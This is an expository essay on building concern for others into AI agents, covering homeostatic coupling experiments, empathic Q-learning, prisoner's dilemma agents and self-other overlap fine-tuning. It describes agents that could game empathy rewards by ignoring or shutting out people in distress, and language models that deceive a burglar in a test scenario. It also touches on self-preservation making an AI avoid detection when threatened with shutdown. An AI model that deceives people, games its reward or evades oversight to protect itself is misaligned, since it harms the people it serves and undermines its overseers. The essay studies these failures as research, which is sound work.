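The experiment with Elaine shows why developers should give an agent a way out when they test whether it cares. Suppose an agent loses 5 points whenever it registers a person's distress. It can avoid that loss by helping, which uses 2 points, or by ignoring the person's messages, which uses 0.5. If the developers make the agent read every message, it will help each time, because losing 2 points is better than losing 5. Once it can ignore messages, it will do that instead. Among Batson's low-empathy students, giving them a way out reduced helping from 64% to 18%.

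Replacing the agent's distress with something like the warm feeling that compassion training produces would not solve this. If the agent gains points for *having* a compassionate response, it can collect them without helping anyone, and it has a reason to keep sufferers nearby. The points would have to depend on how the person fares, including after the agent stops looking.

An agent that really values the person in front of it may still treat others unfairly. Imagine a hospital assistant that talks to one patient while two others appear only as entries in a queue. Moving the first patient forward would benefit her by 5 units and harm each of the others by 4. An agent that weights all three equally refuses, because the total harm of 8 exceeds the benefit. An agent that gives her full weight and the others a weight of 0.2 counts only 1.6 units of harm, so it moves her forward.

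Developers could detect this by repeating the test with a different patient talking each time. If the talking patient always moves up, although nobody's medical needs have changed, the agent is favouring whoever has its attention. But an agent that cares about none of the patients would also pass this test, so developers also have to check whether the agent will give something up for any of them when it could simply end the conversation.

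## Simulated agents that share a partner's hunger

Batson could only infer from people's choices whether they valued Elaine's welfare. An engineer can write another's welfare into an artificial agent's objective and see what the agent does. Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University and Kingson Man of the company Feeling Machines did this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They tested whether a simulated agent with food would feed a hungry partner just because it could see the partner's hunger, or only if that hunger also counted as its own.

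### Reward as relief from hunger

Animals survive by keeping their temperature, blood sugar and other internal states within narrow limits, which physiologists call homeostasis. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the programmer gives an agent an internal state, such as an energy level, and a healthy value for it. The agent's drive, written *D*, measures how far the state is from that healthy value. The agent earns reward when its drive falls:

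*reward = β × (drive before the step − drive after it)*

Here β is a constant that scales the reward. An agent gets a positive reward when it eats while hungry, a negative reward when it becomes hungry, and roughly zero when it stays healthy. "Hunger" is only a number, and the experiments don't depend on whether the agent feels it.

Yoshida and Man based their first task on Frans de Waal's observation that a capuchin monkey with food will share it through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at each step to EAT or PASS. The other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

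The researchers compared four kinds of Possessor:

- **None:** it senses only its own energy, and only its own drive affects its reward.
- **Cognitive:** it also sees the Partner's energy, but its reward is the same as before.
- **Affective:** it cannot see the Partner's energy, but the Partner's drive counts towards its own.
- **Full:** it sees the Partner's energy, and the Partner's drive counts towards its own.

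In the affective and full conditions, the Possessor's total drive is

*D = D_possessor + w × D_partner*

with *w* set at 0.5. Yoshida and Man call this homeostatic coupling.

### One step of the food-sharing task

An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. The following calculation is not in the paper and covers only the next step.

Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor passes the food, the Partner's drive falls by about 2.94, and a coupled Possessor counts half of that, 1.47, as a reduction in its own drive. But by not eating, the Possessor runs a 10% risk of becoming Low itself, which raises its expected drive by 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29. Since 1.47 is greater than 0.29, a coupled Possessor passes the food. An uncoupled one eats it, because passing would only raise its expected drive.

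On these figures, any *w* above 0.1 makes a well-fed Possessor feed a hungry Partner. If both are Low, eating reduces the Possessor's total drive by 2.94 and passing reduces it by only 1.47, so it eats first. It would feed the Partner first only if *w* exceeded 1. The sacrifice in this task is therefore small, since the Possessor accepts a slight risk of hunger to feed the Partner but does not go hungry to do so.

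### What the agents learned

Yoshida and Man trained each kind of Possessor 20 times. Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food, whether or not it could see the Partner's energy. With coupling, it kept both agents alive much longer.

In the full condition, the coupled Possessor tended to pass food when the Partner was Low. In the affective condition, it passed food often, whatever the Partner's state, and so gave the Partner more than it needed.

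The term "affective empathy" overstates what this second strategy does. The Partner's hunger affects the Possessor's reward during training, but the Possessor never observes that hunger, so after training it cannot respond when the Partner's need changes. It has a habit of sharing that suits an average Partner. Only the full condition produced an agent that adjusts its help to the Partner's need.

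In the next experiment, helping takes more steps. The Partner stays at the left end of a corridor with five positions, and the food is at the right end. The Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number that falls by 0.003 each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The healthy value is 0, and the run ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1.

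In the corridor, drive is the square of energy's distance from its healthy value of 0, so the same meal reduces drive more in a hungrier agent. Raising energy from −0.5 to −0.4 reduces drive by 0.09, but raising it from −0.2 to −0.1 reduces drive by only 0.03. Ignoring the walk, a Possessor at −0.2 therefore gains 0.045 (half of 0.09) by feeding a Partner at −0.5, compared with 0.03 by eating. Overfeeding does harm because energy above 0 raises drive again.

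In a third task, both agents move around an open field and either can help the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and occasional accidents have the same effect. In one recorded sequence, a coupled agent collected food and brought it to an immobile partner, which could then move again. Uncoupled agents did not learn to help in either the corridor or the field.

### Reading a partner by reading oneself

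In these experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level, which no animal knows about another. Yoshida and Man had suggested in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), that agents might infer each other's states from visible behaviour, and in 2025 they tried this.

Each agent has an "expression", a set of five numbers that the other agent can observe, as a person can see a face. A small neural network turns the agent's energy level into its expression. The researchers set the network's weights at random, then kept them fixed and gave both agents the same network.

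The Possessor has access to both its own energy and its own expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to estimate its energy from its expression, correcting the decoder whenever the estimate is wrong. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression. If the Possessor shows a certain pattern when its own energy is −0.6, the decoder estimates the Partner's energy as −0.6 when the Partner shows the same pattern.

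Runs in the corridor lasted the following average numbers of steps. The ranges cover two versions of the experiment, one in which the Possessor chose its actions using the Partner's raw expression and one in which it used the decoded energy level.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

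A Partner that starts at the healthy value and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps, so the cognitive Possessors did about as well as one that never fed the Partner. The difference between the affective and full conditions is less certain because the averages have margins of error of roughly 370 to 560 steps.

The results in the right-hand column surprised Yoshida and Man. An untrained decoder turns expressions into arbitrary numbers, yet coupled Possessors that used one still kept the Partner alive three to five times as long as cognitive Possessors did. Yoshida and Man saw nothing similar in the food-sharing task. They suspect the effect has to do with continuous energy levels but do not claim to understand it.

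One possible explanation is that even an arbitrary number changes when the Partner eats. The Possessor may learn to keep that number steady, which sometimes happens to keep the Partner's energy within the safe range. The margins of error, about 800 steps, are consistent with a method that works for some random decoders and fails for others. If this is right, an agent can keep its partner alive for a long time while pursuing something only loosely connected to the partner's welfare.

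Even the trained decoder works only because both agents express hunger the same way. If the Partner's expression for "well fed" matched the Possessor's for "starving", the Possessor would overfeed it and could not notice the mistake. Damian Milton's double empathy problem concerns a similar failure between people. The decoder also learns only from states the Possessor has been in, so a Possessor that has never come close to starving has no examples of what starving looks like. Because the expressions are fixed, a Partner cannot exaggerate its hunger to get more food, though a person or a rival program might.

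### Imagining oneself in the cat's place

An earlier method also assumes that others resemble oneself. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman start from the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. They wanted to prevent a robot from causing harm that its designers forgot to penalize, such as vacuuming the cat.

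Their agent learns Q-values, which estimate how much future reward it can expect from taking a given action in a given situation. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns these estimates from experience. Bussmann and colleagues add the following steps:

- After each move, the agent constructs an imaginary scene in which it and the other agent have swapped places.
- It uses its own Q-values to estimate how good it would be to be in the other's position.
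- It averages this estimate with the value of its own situation and learns to choose actions that make the average high.

A selfishness setting determines the weights in the average. At 1 the agent considers only itself, and at 0 it considers only the other. At 0.5 it counts both equally, which corresponds roughly to *w* = 1.

In the first test, a robot shares a grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot gets one point for every step it survives, up to 500. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The run ends if the robot is harmed, but a harmed cat just leaves the grid. The cat is the only danger, so harming it makes survival easier. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. The less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually managed to survive without harming it.

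This is a harder test than food-sharing in one respect, because the robot gives up an advantage by sparing the cat. However, an ordinary robot penalized 100 points for harming the cat also learned to avoid it. Unlike the penalty, the empathic method doesn't require anyone to think of the cat beforehand.

In the second test, a robot and a human can collect nine batteries. The first battery each of them takes is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4 points, whereas a split of five and four gives the pair a total of 7.4. The robot divided the batteries most equally when its selfishness was 0.5. At 0.25, it kept fewer than the human got.

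Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the place-swapping by hand. They also gave the robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of view. A more basic limit is that the robot uses its own rewards to evaluate the cat's situation. A robot that benefits from plugging itself into a wall socket would treat being near one as good for the cat too. The team suggests combining the method with ways of learning what others want, or letting the other agent signal when something has hurt it.

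A later system, *EMOTE* (2023), addresses part of this problem by learning to translate between the two agents' situations. In one simulated world, each agent collects its own kind of pellet. When the learner imagines itself as the other agent, the system tends to replace the learner's pellets, which the other agent has no use for, with bare floor. It treats the other agent's pellets as the learner treats its own. The learner still has to find something in its own experience that corresponds to what the other agent values, which may be impossible if the two are very different.

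### How much follows from the design

Yoshida and Man conclude that their agents help only when a partner's distress can affect their own well-being. This is true of their agents, but largely because of how they were built. Reward is the fall in drive, so adding *w* × *D_partner* to the Possessor's drive adds *w* times any fall in *D_partner* to its reward. The Possessor's objective then amounts to its own payoff plus *w* times the Partner's welfare. Yoshida and Man also worked out that eating is always best for an uncoupled Possessor in the food-sharing task, whatever it can see, so a cognitive Possessor would have helped only if it had failed to learn the task.

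The results also do not rule out that noticing another's need can lead a self-interested agent to help. When the Partner starves, the run ends for both agents, but a well-fed Possessor loses almost no reward because it was earning roughly zero anyway. If it had earned a point for every step it survived, as Bussmann's robot did, it would have had a selfish reason to keep the Partner alive, and seeing the Partner's energy would have been useful.

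In the open field, an agent has little incentive to help its partner now so that the partner can rescue it later. Each agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the training method discounts future reward by 1% per step, so a rescue that far away adds almost nothing to the reward the agent learns to maximize. Agents trained with less discounting might have learned to help each other without coupling.

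The experiments do show that an agent with a single added term can learn, by an ordinary method, to fetch, carry and hand over food, and that an agent can estimate the term from another's expressions. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) found that an agent that plans ahead using only its own predicted internal state also fetched and delivered food once it was coupled to its partner. Switching off the coupling or shuffling the partner's signal stopped the helping, but a sham change to the system did not.

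In a one-step version of Sanyal's task, the agent switched from eating to passing at a coupling strength of about 0.91, far above the 0.1 calculated for Yoshida and Man's task. A coupling strength that is sufficient in one situation may therefore be much too low in another. Coupling also did not guarantee a rescue when the agents used energy faster. Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about empathy or altruism.

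None of these tasks includes a way out like the one Batson gave some of the students watching Elaine. Suppose the Possessor could close a shutter between itself and a hungry Partner, and an unseen Partner added nothing to its drive. Closing the shutter would reduce its drive by 1.50 permanently, while passing food would reduce it by 1.47 and have to be repeated, so the Possessor would close the shutter. This would gain it nothing in Yoshida and Man's first experiments, where reward depends on the Partner's real energy, but a robot outside a simulation would have to estimate that energy, as their decoder does.

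### Does a caring machine need a body that can be harmed?

The idea behind coupling comes from a broader argument by Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They point out that engineers tend to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without saying whose. Living things have their own goal of staying alive, and their feelings reflect how well they are doing. Man and Damasio propose robots that must also keep themselves in working order. Such robots might have soft bodies full of sensors, so that they could detect a cut in their "skin" as a danger and repair it.

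Man and Damasio expect this to give a machine its own reasons to act and to help it handle problems its programmers did not foresee. But a machine that cares about its survival might also put itself ahead of people. According to *Science News*' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they answer that a robot with real feelings would behave ethically if its design tied those feelings to the feelings of others. Their two rules for robots are to feel good and to feel empathy. The article calls the claim a bit optimistic.

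Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, went further, arguing that machines with only cognitive empathy will tend towards "sociopathic behaviors" and that artificial vulnerability is *necessary* to prevent this. Damasio still defends the idea. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, he argues that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

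Yoshida and Man's equation gives a reason to doubt that an agent must be vulnerable itself to care for another. If we delete *D_possessor*, the agent has no needs of its own, and its only reward comes from the Partner's welfare. It would feed the Partner whenever the Partner was hungry, with no conflict. Yoshida and Man did not test such an agent, so their results can't show that vulnerability is necessary.

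Vulnerability is not sufficient either. People with psychopathy have bodies that can starve and bleed, and Yoshida and Man's uncoupled Possessors could also go hungry. In both the simulations and Man and Damasio's proposal, something other than vulnerability has to link the agent to others.

Defenders could reply that an agent needs states of its own to understand other people's. The decoder supports them to some extent, since the Possessor learned what hunger looks like from its own hunger. But a machine could also learn this from people who report how they feel, which may work better for people whose bodies are nothing like a robot's. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the abilities an empathic system needs depend on its use. A program that helps a nurse notice pain may need no body, while a robot that lifts patients might benefit from knowing what a fall does to its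 own body.

A need to survive also creates a conflict between the machine's needs and those of others. At *w* = 0.5, a hungry Possessor feeds itself first. Animals may behave similarly, since the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that a lack of energy hinders helping. A robot with a low battery might go to its charger before helping someone who has fallen. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could simply teach it to avoid detection, and a machine built to protect itself would have more reason to do so.

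Man and Damasio's idea may not require a soft body. As Crable describes it, developers would define some internal variables as the system's "integrity" or "health", which bad actions would upset and good actions would restore. But someone would still have to decide which actions are good, and a program would have to recognise them, which is no easier than writing any other reward function.

If the proposal works as intended, it also raises a moral problem, because a machine that really felt hunger would have a welfare of its own. Its developers would have to justify making it hungry so that it would care about people. The review *Artificial consciousness* describes a call to suspend research on conscious machines until 2050 because they might be able to suffer. It also mentions suggestions for limiting that suffering, such as giving machines something like a meditative state.

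## Simulated agents that give weight to an opponent's payoff

In Yoshida and Man's simulations, the partner that waited for food could not cheat the agent that fed it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated agents whose partners can take advantage of them. Each agent predicts what its partner will do and separately gives the partner's payoff a weight, λ. The researchers could vary the prediction and the weight independently to find out which makes agents cooperate.

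### The prisoner's dilemma

The agents play a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they score points as follows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

A player who wants only points for itself does better by defecting, which earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the repeated version, they play many rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves.

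### How the agents choose

The agents are based on active inference, a theory of how an agent learns about its surroundings and chooses actions. An active inference agent keeps a model of the world and revises it to fit what it observes. It scores each possible action by its "expected free energy", written *G*, and prefers low scores. An action gets a low score if it is likely to bring about outcomes the agent wants or to teach it something useful.

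Albarracin and colleagues combine two such scores:

*G_social = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other*

In this game, *G_self* is the negative of the agent's expected points, and *G_other* is the negative of its partner's. Leaving aside the value of information, the agent therefore favours the action with the highest value of (1 − λ) × its own expected points + λ × its partner's. It considers only its own points at λ = 0 and only its partner's at λ = 1. The other-regarding weight *w* used earlier equals λ / (1 − λ), so an agent with λ = 0.5 has *w* = 1 and values both players' points equally.

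The results do not depend on accepting active inference as a theory of the mind. Albarracin and colleagues expect similar behavior from any design that separates predictions about a partner from the value placed on the partner's outcomes.

The researchers set λ by hand and keep it fixed throughout the game, so the model can show the effects of concern but not its origin. They intend λ to represent only empathic concern. The agents don't share or catch each other's emotions, and they have no bodily needs like the hunger in Yoshida and Man's simulations. They know exactly how many points each outcome is worth to the partner, so they cannot be wrong about what is good for it.

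### Two thresholds for cooperation

The following arithmetic, which is not in the paper, shows how large λ must be before an agent cooperates. It considers one round at a time.

Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate. If it cooperates too, both get 3 points, which it values at 3 whatever λ is. If it defects, it gets 5 and the partner gets 0, which it values at 5(1 − λ). Cooperating is better when 3 > 5(1 − λ), that is, when λ exceeds 0.4.

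If the agent expects its partner to defect, cooperating gives the agent 0 points and the partner 5, an outcome the agent values at 5λ. Defecting gives each player 1 point, which the agent values at 1. Cooperating is better when 5λ > 1, so λ only has to exceed 0.2.

It therefore takes less concern to cooperate with an expected cheat than with an expected cooperator. The agent gives up 1 point to provide 4 when its partner cheats, but gives up 2 points to provide 3 when its partner cooperates. An agent with λ = 0.3 would cooperate with partners it expects to cheat and cheat partners it expects to cooperate. Most people would find this perverse, but the formula includes only points, not what either player has done to deserve them.

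The paper puts the change to mutual cooperation at 0.420 and 0.451 when both agents have the same λ. Both figures are close to the higher threshold, as we would expect if each agent usually predicts that the other will cooperate. The second figure is where mutual cooperation rises fastest as λ increases, and it is above 0.4 partly because the agents choose with some randomness. When the two actions are equally good, each agent cooperates half the time, so both cooperate in only a quarter of rounds. Mutual cooperation rises fastest when each agent cooperates about two-thirds of the time, which requires a slightly higher λ. Including the paper's level of randomness in the calculation above moves the threshold from 0.40 to about 0.43.

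### How often the agents cooperated

The next table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same λ and were learning about each other as they played.

| λ | Equivalent *w* | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 19.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 53.0% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 82.9% |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 99.1% |

Even when two agents valued each other's points as highly as their own (λ = 0.5), at least one defected in about one round in six. At that weight, an agent that expects cooperation values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2.5, so a little randomness is enough to make it defect occasionally. Cooperation became nearly certain only when each agent valued the other's points more than twice as highly as its own.

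Results at lower values of λ are harder to interpret. For an agent with λ = 0.2, one set of simulations in the paper gives mutual cooperation in 49% of rounds and another gives 1.8%. The stated settings are alike, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The thresholds may explain it. An agent at 0.2 that expects defection has no preference between cooperating and defecting, so it cooperates half the time. If it expects cooperation, it cooperates only 1.8% of the time at the same level of randomness. With a partner that nearly always cooperates, these rates would produce almost exactly the two reported figures. If so, the agents in the two sets were making different predictions, and neither figure shows the effect of λ = 0.2 alone.

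### Better prediction and more planning

An agent that learns about its partner begins with many guesses about how readily the partner cooperates, how strongly it reciprocates cooperation, how consistently it chooses and how large its λ is. After each of the partner's moves, the agent gives more credence to the guesses that predicted that move.

This learning made agents slightly more likely to cooperate with a cooperative partner, mainly when their own λ was near the threshold. Agents with a low λ still defected most of the time, even after learning that their partner was cooperative. When both agents had a λ of 0 but could still learn, they almost never both cooperated. A sufficiently large λ produced cooperation with the same learning method.

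Albarracin and colleagues see a "coarse formal analogy" with psychopathy here. The analogy is imperfect because an agent at λ = 0 has no capacity for concern, whereas offenders with psychopathy may have one that they seldom use unprompted.

The result at λ = 0 also follows largely from the rules of the game. If a selfish agent considers only the current round, defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever it predicts its opponent will do, so even perfect predictions couldn't make it cooperate. Yoshida and Man's comparison had a similar weakness. A fairer test of prediction would use a selfish agent that plans ahead and a partner that responds to its behavior.

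One such partner follows a strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose a selfish agent with an accurate model of this partner looks two rounds ahead. If it cooperates now and defects next time, it gets 3 + 5 = 8 points. If it defects now, the partner will defect next time, so it gets at most 5 + 1 = 6. It therefore cooperates now and plans to defect in the next round, but when that round comes, it repeats the calculation and cooperates again. As long as it keeps looking two rounds ahead, it can cooperate for the whole game without giving its partner's points any weight.

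In a similar case in the simulations, the agents did have some concern for their opponent (λ = 0.3), and they cooperated much more with tit-for-tat when they planned further ahead. But when two agents with equal λ played each other, planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation near the threshold, because cooperating now did little to make the partner cooperate later.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, concluded that planning ahead undermines cooperation unless λ is high. The August revision still finds large drops in cooperation in a simplified test where agents don't update their view of how the partner behaves. At λ = 0.3, mutual cooperation in that test fell from 78% when agents considered one round to 56% when they considered four. But the results with tit-for-tat show that the effect of planning depends on whether the partner rewards cooperation.

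Albarracin and colleagues accept that patient self-interest may explain some of the cooperation they attribute to λ. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence that an agent values its partner, since the partner sees every move and can retaliate. An experimenter could learn more by telling the agent that a particular round is the last. A selfish agent has no reason to cooperate in that round, but an agent with λ above 0.4 still has one if it expects its partner to cooperate.

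### Exploitation

In another test, an agent with λ = 0.6 played 100 rounds against each of several fixed strategies and cooperated in 97–100% of rounds against each one. Against a partner that always defected, it earned 0 points per round and the partner earned 5. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. Against a selfish agent with λ = 0, it earned 4.9 points per round less than its opponent, about the same gap.

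By its own standard, the agent is right to cooperate with a defector, because it values cooperating at 0.6 × 5 = 3 and defecting at 1. It gives up 1 point per round so that its partner gets 4 more, and it puts more weight on the partner's points than on its own (*w* = 1.5).

In this game, no fixed λ lets an agent both cooperate with cooperators and protect itself from defectors. Agents that expect cooperation from each other need a λ above 0.4 to cooperate reliably, but a defector can exploit them at any λ above 0.2.

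This depends on the payoffs, however. Suppose mutual cooperation paid 4 points each and mutual defection 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. The threshold for cooperating would then be 0.2 with a cooperator and 0.6 with a defector. An agent with λ = 0.4 would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, although its concern for the partner would be the same in both cases. Exploitation is a serious danger for an agent with fixed concern when it can help a defector while losing few points itself, as in the game the researchers chose.

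People sometimes cooperate with a known defector too. Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, had 60 female students play a single round after learning that the other person had already defected. Of those who had been led to feel empathy for her, 45% cooperated, compared with 5% of the rest. Empathy evidently made some students willing to lose out to someone who had just defected against them. But more than half of the students led to feel empathy still defected, and those who cooperated could lose only once.

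It is debatable whether such generosity is a fault. A nurse who looks after an abusive patient gives more than she gets, and most people admire her for it. But a negotiating assistant with the same disposition would give away its user's money, and other parties would soon learn to take advantage of it.

### Spite as a negative weight

Because λ runs from 0 to 1, it can't represent an agent that prefers its partner to lose. The researchers therefore also tried separate weights for the agent's own points and its partner's. If both weights are positive, only their ratio affects which action the agent prefers. Doubling both makes the agent choose that action more consistently but doesn't make it kinder. A negative weight on the partner's points represents spite, and a negative weight on the agent's own points represents self-abnegation, counting its own loss as a gain.

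A single round of the prisoner's dilemma is a poor test for spite because indifferent and spiteful agents both have reason to defect, though the spiteful agent prefers defection more strongly. To tell them apart, an experimenter could add a third action that takes 1 point from the agent and 3 from the partner. An indifferent agent would never choose this action over doing nothing, but an agent with *w* below −1/3 would. Developers who test only whether a system cooperates could mistake a malicious system for a selfish one.

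Earlier work in game theory also built these attitudes into players' payoffs. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) found that partial altruism can make payoffs more equal, while partial spite or self-abnegation may make them less equal. Self-abnegation can increase inequality even though the player wishes the other no harm, much as the most caring of Albarracin's agents ended up with nothing.

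### Concern that depends on the partner's conduct

As a remedy, Albarracin and colleagues propose letting λ change during the game. The agent already estimates how much weight its partner gives to the agent's payoff, but it uses this estimate only to predict the partner's moves. It could also use the estimate to lower its own λ after repeated exploitation and raise it when the partner returns cooperation. The researchers have not yet built this into the model. They also suggest letting other players see an agent's past moves, so that a defector gets a bad reputation. This would make selfish agents more cooperative without giving them any concern for others.

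*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent called LASE that gives part of its reward to other players at each step and adjusts how much each one gets. To set a player's share, LASE compares how well it expects to do after that player's actual move with how well it would have expected to do on average, given the moves that player was likely to make.

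For example, suppose that in a two-player game LASE estimates it will get 10 points if its partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects. It assigns them equal probability, so the average is 7. If the partner cooperates, LASE divides the improvement over the average (10 − 7 = 3) by the full range (10 − 4 = 6) and gives the partner half its reward. If the partner defects, the result is negative, so LASE gives nothing.

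This protects LASE from exploitation, but it also has the odd effect that a partner that is always kind receives little, because the size of the gift depends on how much nicer the partner is than LASE expected. If LASE had been 90% sure that the partner would cooperate, the average would have been 9.4 and the gift only 10% of its reward. If it had been certain, it would have given nothing.

A more serious limitation is that LASE measures what the partner has done for it, not what the partner needs. It maximizes the reward it keeps plus the gifts it receives. It would give nothing to an injured stranger who could do nothing for it, and so would fail the test of helping when nobody can return the favour. Such conditional giving resembles a fair trade more than empathic concern.

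Another approach adds a preference for fairness to the concern for an opponent's payoff. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that this combination promotes mutual cooperation in games where players contribute to a shared good. The agents contribute out of altruism and match one another's behaviour because they prefer fairness.

An agent can also reduce its concern enough to protect itself without becoming indifferent. In Albarracin's game, the agent starts defecting against a defector once λ falls below 0.2. At λ = 0.1 it would do so, but it would still refuse to gain 1 point by an act that took 10 from the partner, because it would value its gain at 0.9 and the partner's loss at 1. At λ = 0, it would take the point. A developer who makes concern conditional should therefore set a minimum above zero. Otherwise, repeated provocation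 could switch concern off altogether, which is how Baron-Cohen thinks people become capable of cruelty.

The agent should also be slow to withdraw its concern. In the simulations, pairs with a high λ soon returned to cooperation after one of them defected by chance. An agent that treated every defection as exploitation would not recover this way, and two such agents could punish each other for an accidental defection.

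## Training a language model to represent itself and others alike

Albarracin and colleagues directly set a number for their agents' concern for a partner. A developer can't do that with a finished language model, because nobody knows which of its billions of internal numbers, if any, control its concern for others. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to process text about themselves and text about someone else in similar ways, expecting this to make the models deceive people less.

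The team at the company AE Studio calls the method self-other overlap fine-tuning. The results are early and come from three language models and one small simulation.

### Shared responses to pain

Some of the brain regions that respond when people are in pain also respond when they watch someone else in pain. Carauleanu and colleagues cite evidence that this overlap is stronger in unusually altruistic people and weaker in people with psychopathic traits.

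O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, scanned altruists who had given a kidney to a stranger, and a comparison group, while they waited for pain, felt it, and watched someone they didn't know go through the same thing. The donors' brain activity while they feared pain was more similar to their activity while they watched the other person's fear than it was in the comparison group. This was true both when they simply watched and after a prompt to empathise, though in different regions. For pain itself, the donors showed greater similarity only when they watched without a prompt. The prompt removed the difference between the groups, much as an instruction to empathise shrank the difference between Meffert's psychopathic offenders and her controls.

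The donors had already given their kidneys when they were scanned, so the scans can't show that overlap led them to donate. Overlap may also matter less than what a person feels about the sufferer. In the brain-imaging study *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, participants could give up money to reduce a stranger's pain. The researchers asked whether people do this out of concern or to relieve their own discomfort, and concluded that concern drives it.

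The evidence about psychopathy is less certain. Carauleanu and colleagues rely partly on Decety's study of prisoners, but brain scans of people with psychopathy have given conflicting results.

The team connects overlap to honesty by combining separate findings. Altruists tend to lie less when a lie would harm someone, and people with psychopathic traits tend to deceive more. These correlations make the idea worth testing, but they don't show that more overlap would make anyone more honest.

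The paper also appeals to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers first identified them in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s. In a comment under his essay *Against empathy-by-default*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls many claims about them "pretty sketchy". Carauleanu partly agrees. In the discussion of an earlier talk, *Towards empathy in RL agents and beyond*, he called mirror neurons problematic in both theory and evidence, and said he had avoided describing his data in those terms. Whether the training method works does not depend on what mirror neurons do.

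### How the training works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. These activations are the model's internal representation of the text.

The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. One prompt tells the model that it has the goal of stealing some item, and begins to ask which room it would suggest to itself. The other says that *Bob* has the goal of stealing the item, and begins to ask which room the model would suggest to Bob. Training then repeats three steps:

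- The model processes the "you" prompt, and the software records the activations at one chosen layer.
- The model processes the "Bob" prompt, and the software records the activations at the same layer.
- The software calculates how far apart the two sets are and slightly adjusts the model to bring them closer.

The distance is the mean squared difference:

*loss = average of (activation for "you" − activation for "Bob")²*

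Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4 for "you" and 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 for "Bob". The differences are 0, 0.4 and −0.3. Their squares are 0, 0.16 and 0.09, and the loss is the mean of these, about 0.083. The loss would be zero if the layer's activations were the same for both prompts.

The training prompts contain no examples of honesty, and the software doesn't score the answers the model would have given. Ordinary safety training, by contrast, rewards good answers and may therefore teach a model only to produce answers that look good. Training all three models five times each took only about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor.

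### The burglar and the espresso machine

In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item, such as a plastic fork, and another an expensive one, such as an espresso machine. Only the model knows which is where. The prompt tells the model that it wants to steal the expensive item and keep others from stealing it, and that Bob wants to steal it too. Bob asks where the expensive item is. If the model points him to the cheap one, the researchers count the answer as deceptive.

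They tested each trained model on 250 versions of this story, with items and rooms that had not appeared in training. They also asked the untrained models to be honest with Bob. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers. The number in each model's name is roughly how many billion adjustable values the model has.

| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
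| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The fall is large in all three models. The failure of the honesty request is less informative, because a firmer request might have worked. The researchers tried only one sentence, and the rest of the prompt still told the model to keep the item for itself.

The starting figure for Mistral also seems to depend on the setup. A workshop version of the paper, also titled *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, reports a drop from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same model. In the later version, the researchers told Mistral to start its answer with "I would", because otherwise it didn't deceive Bob more often than chance.

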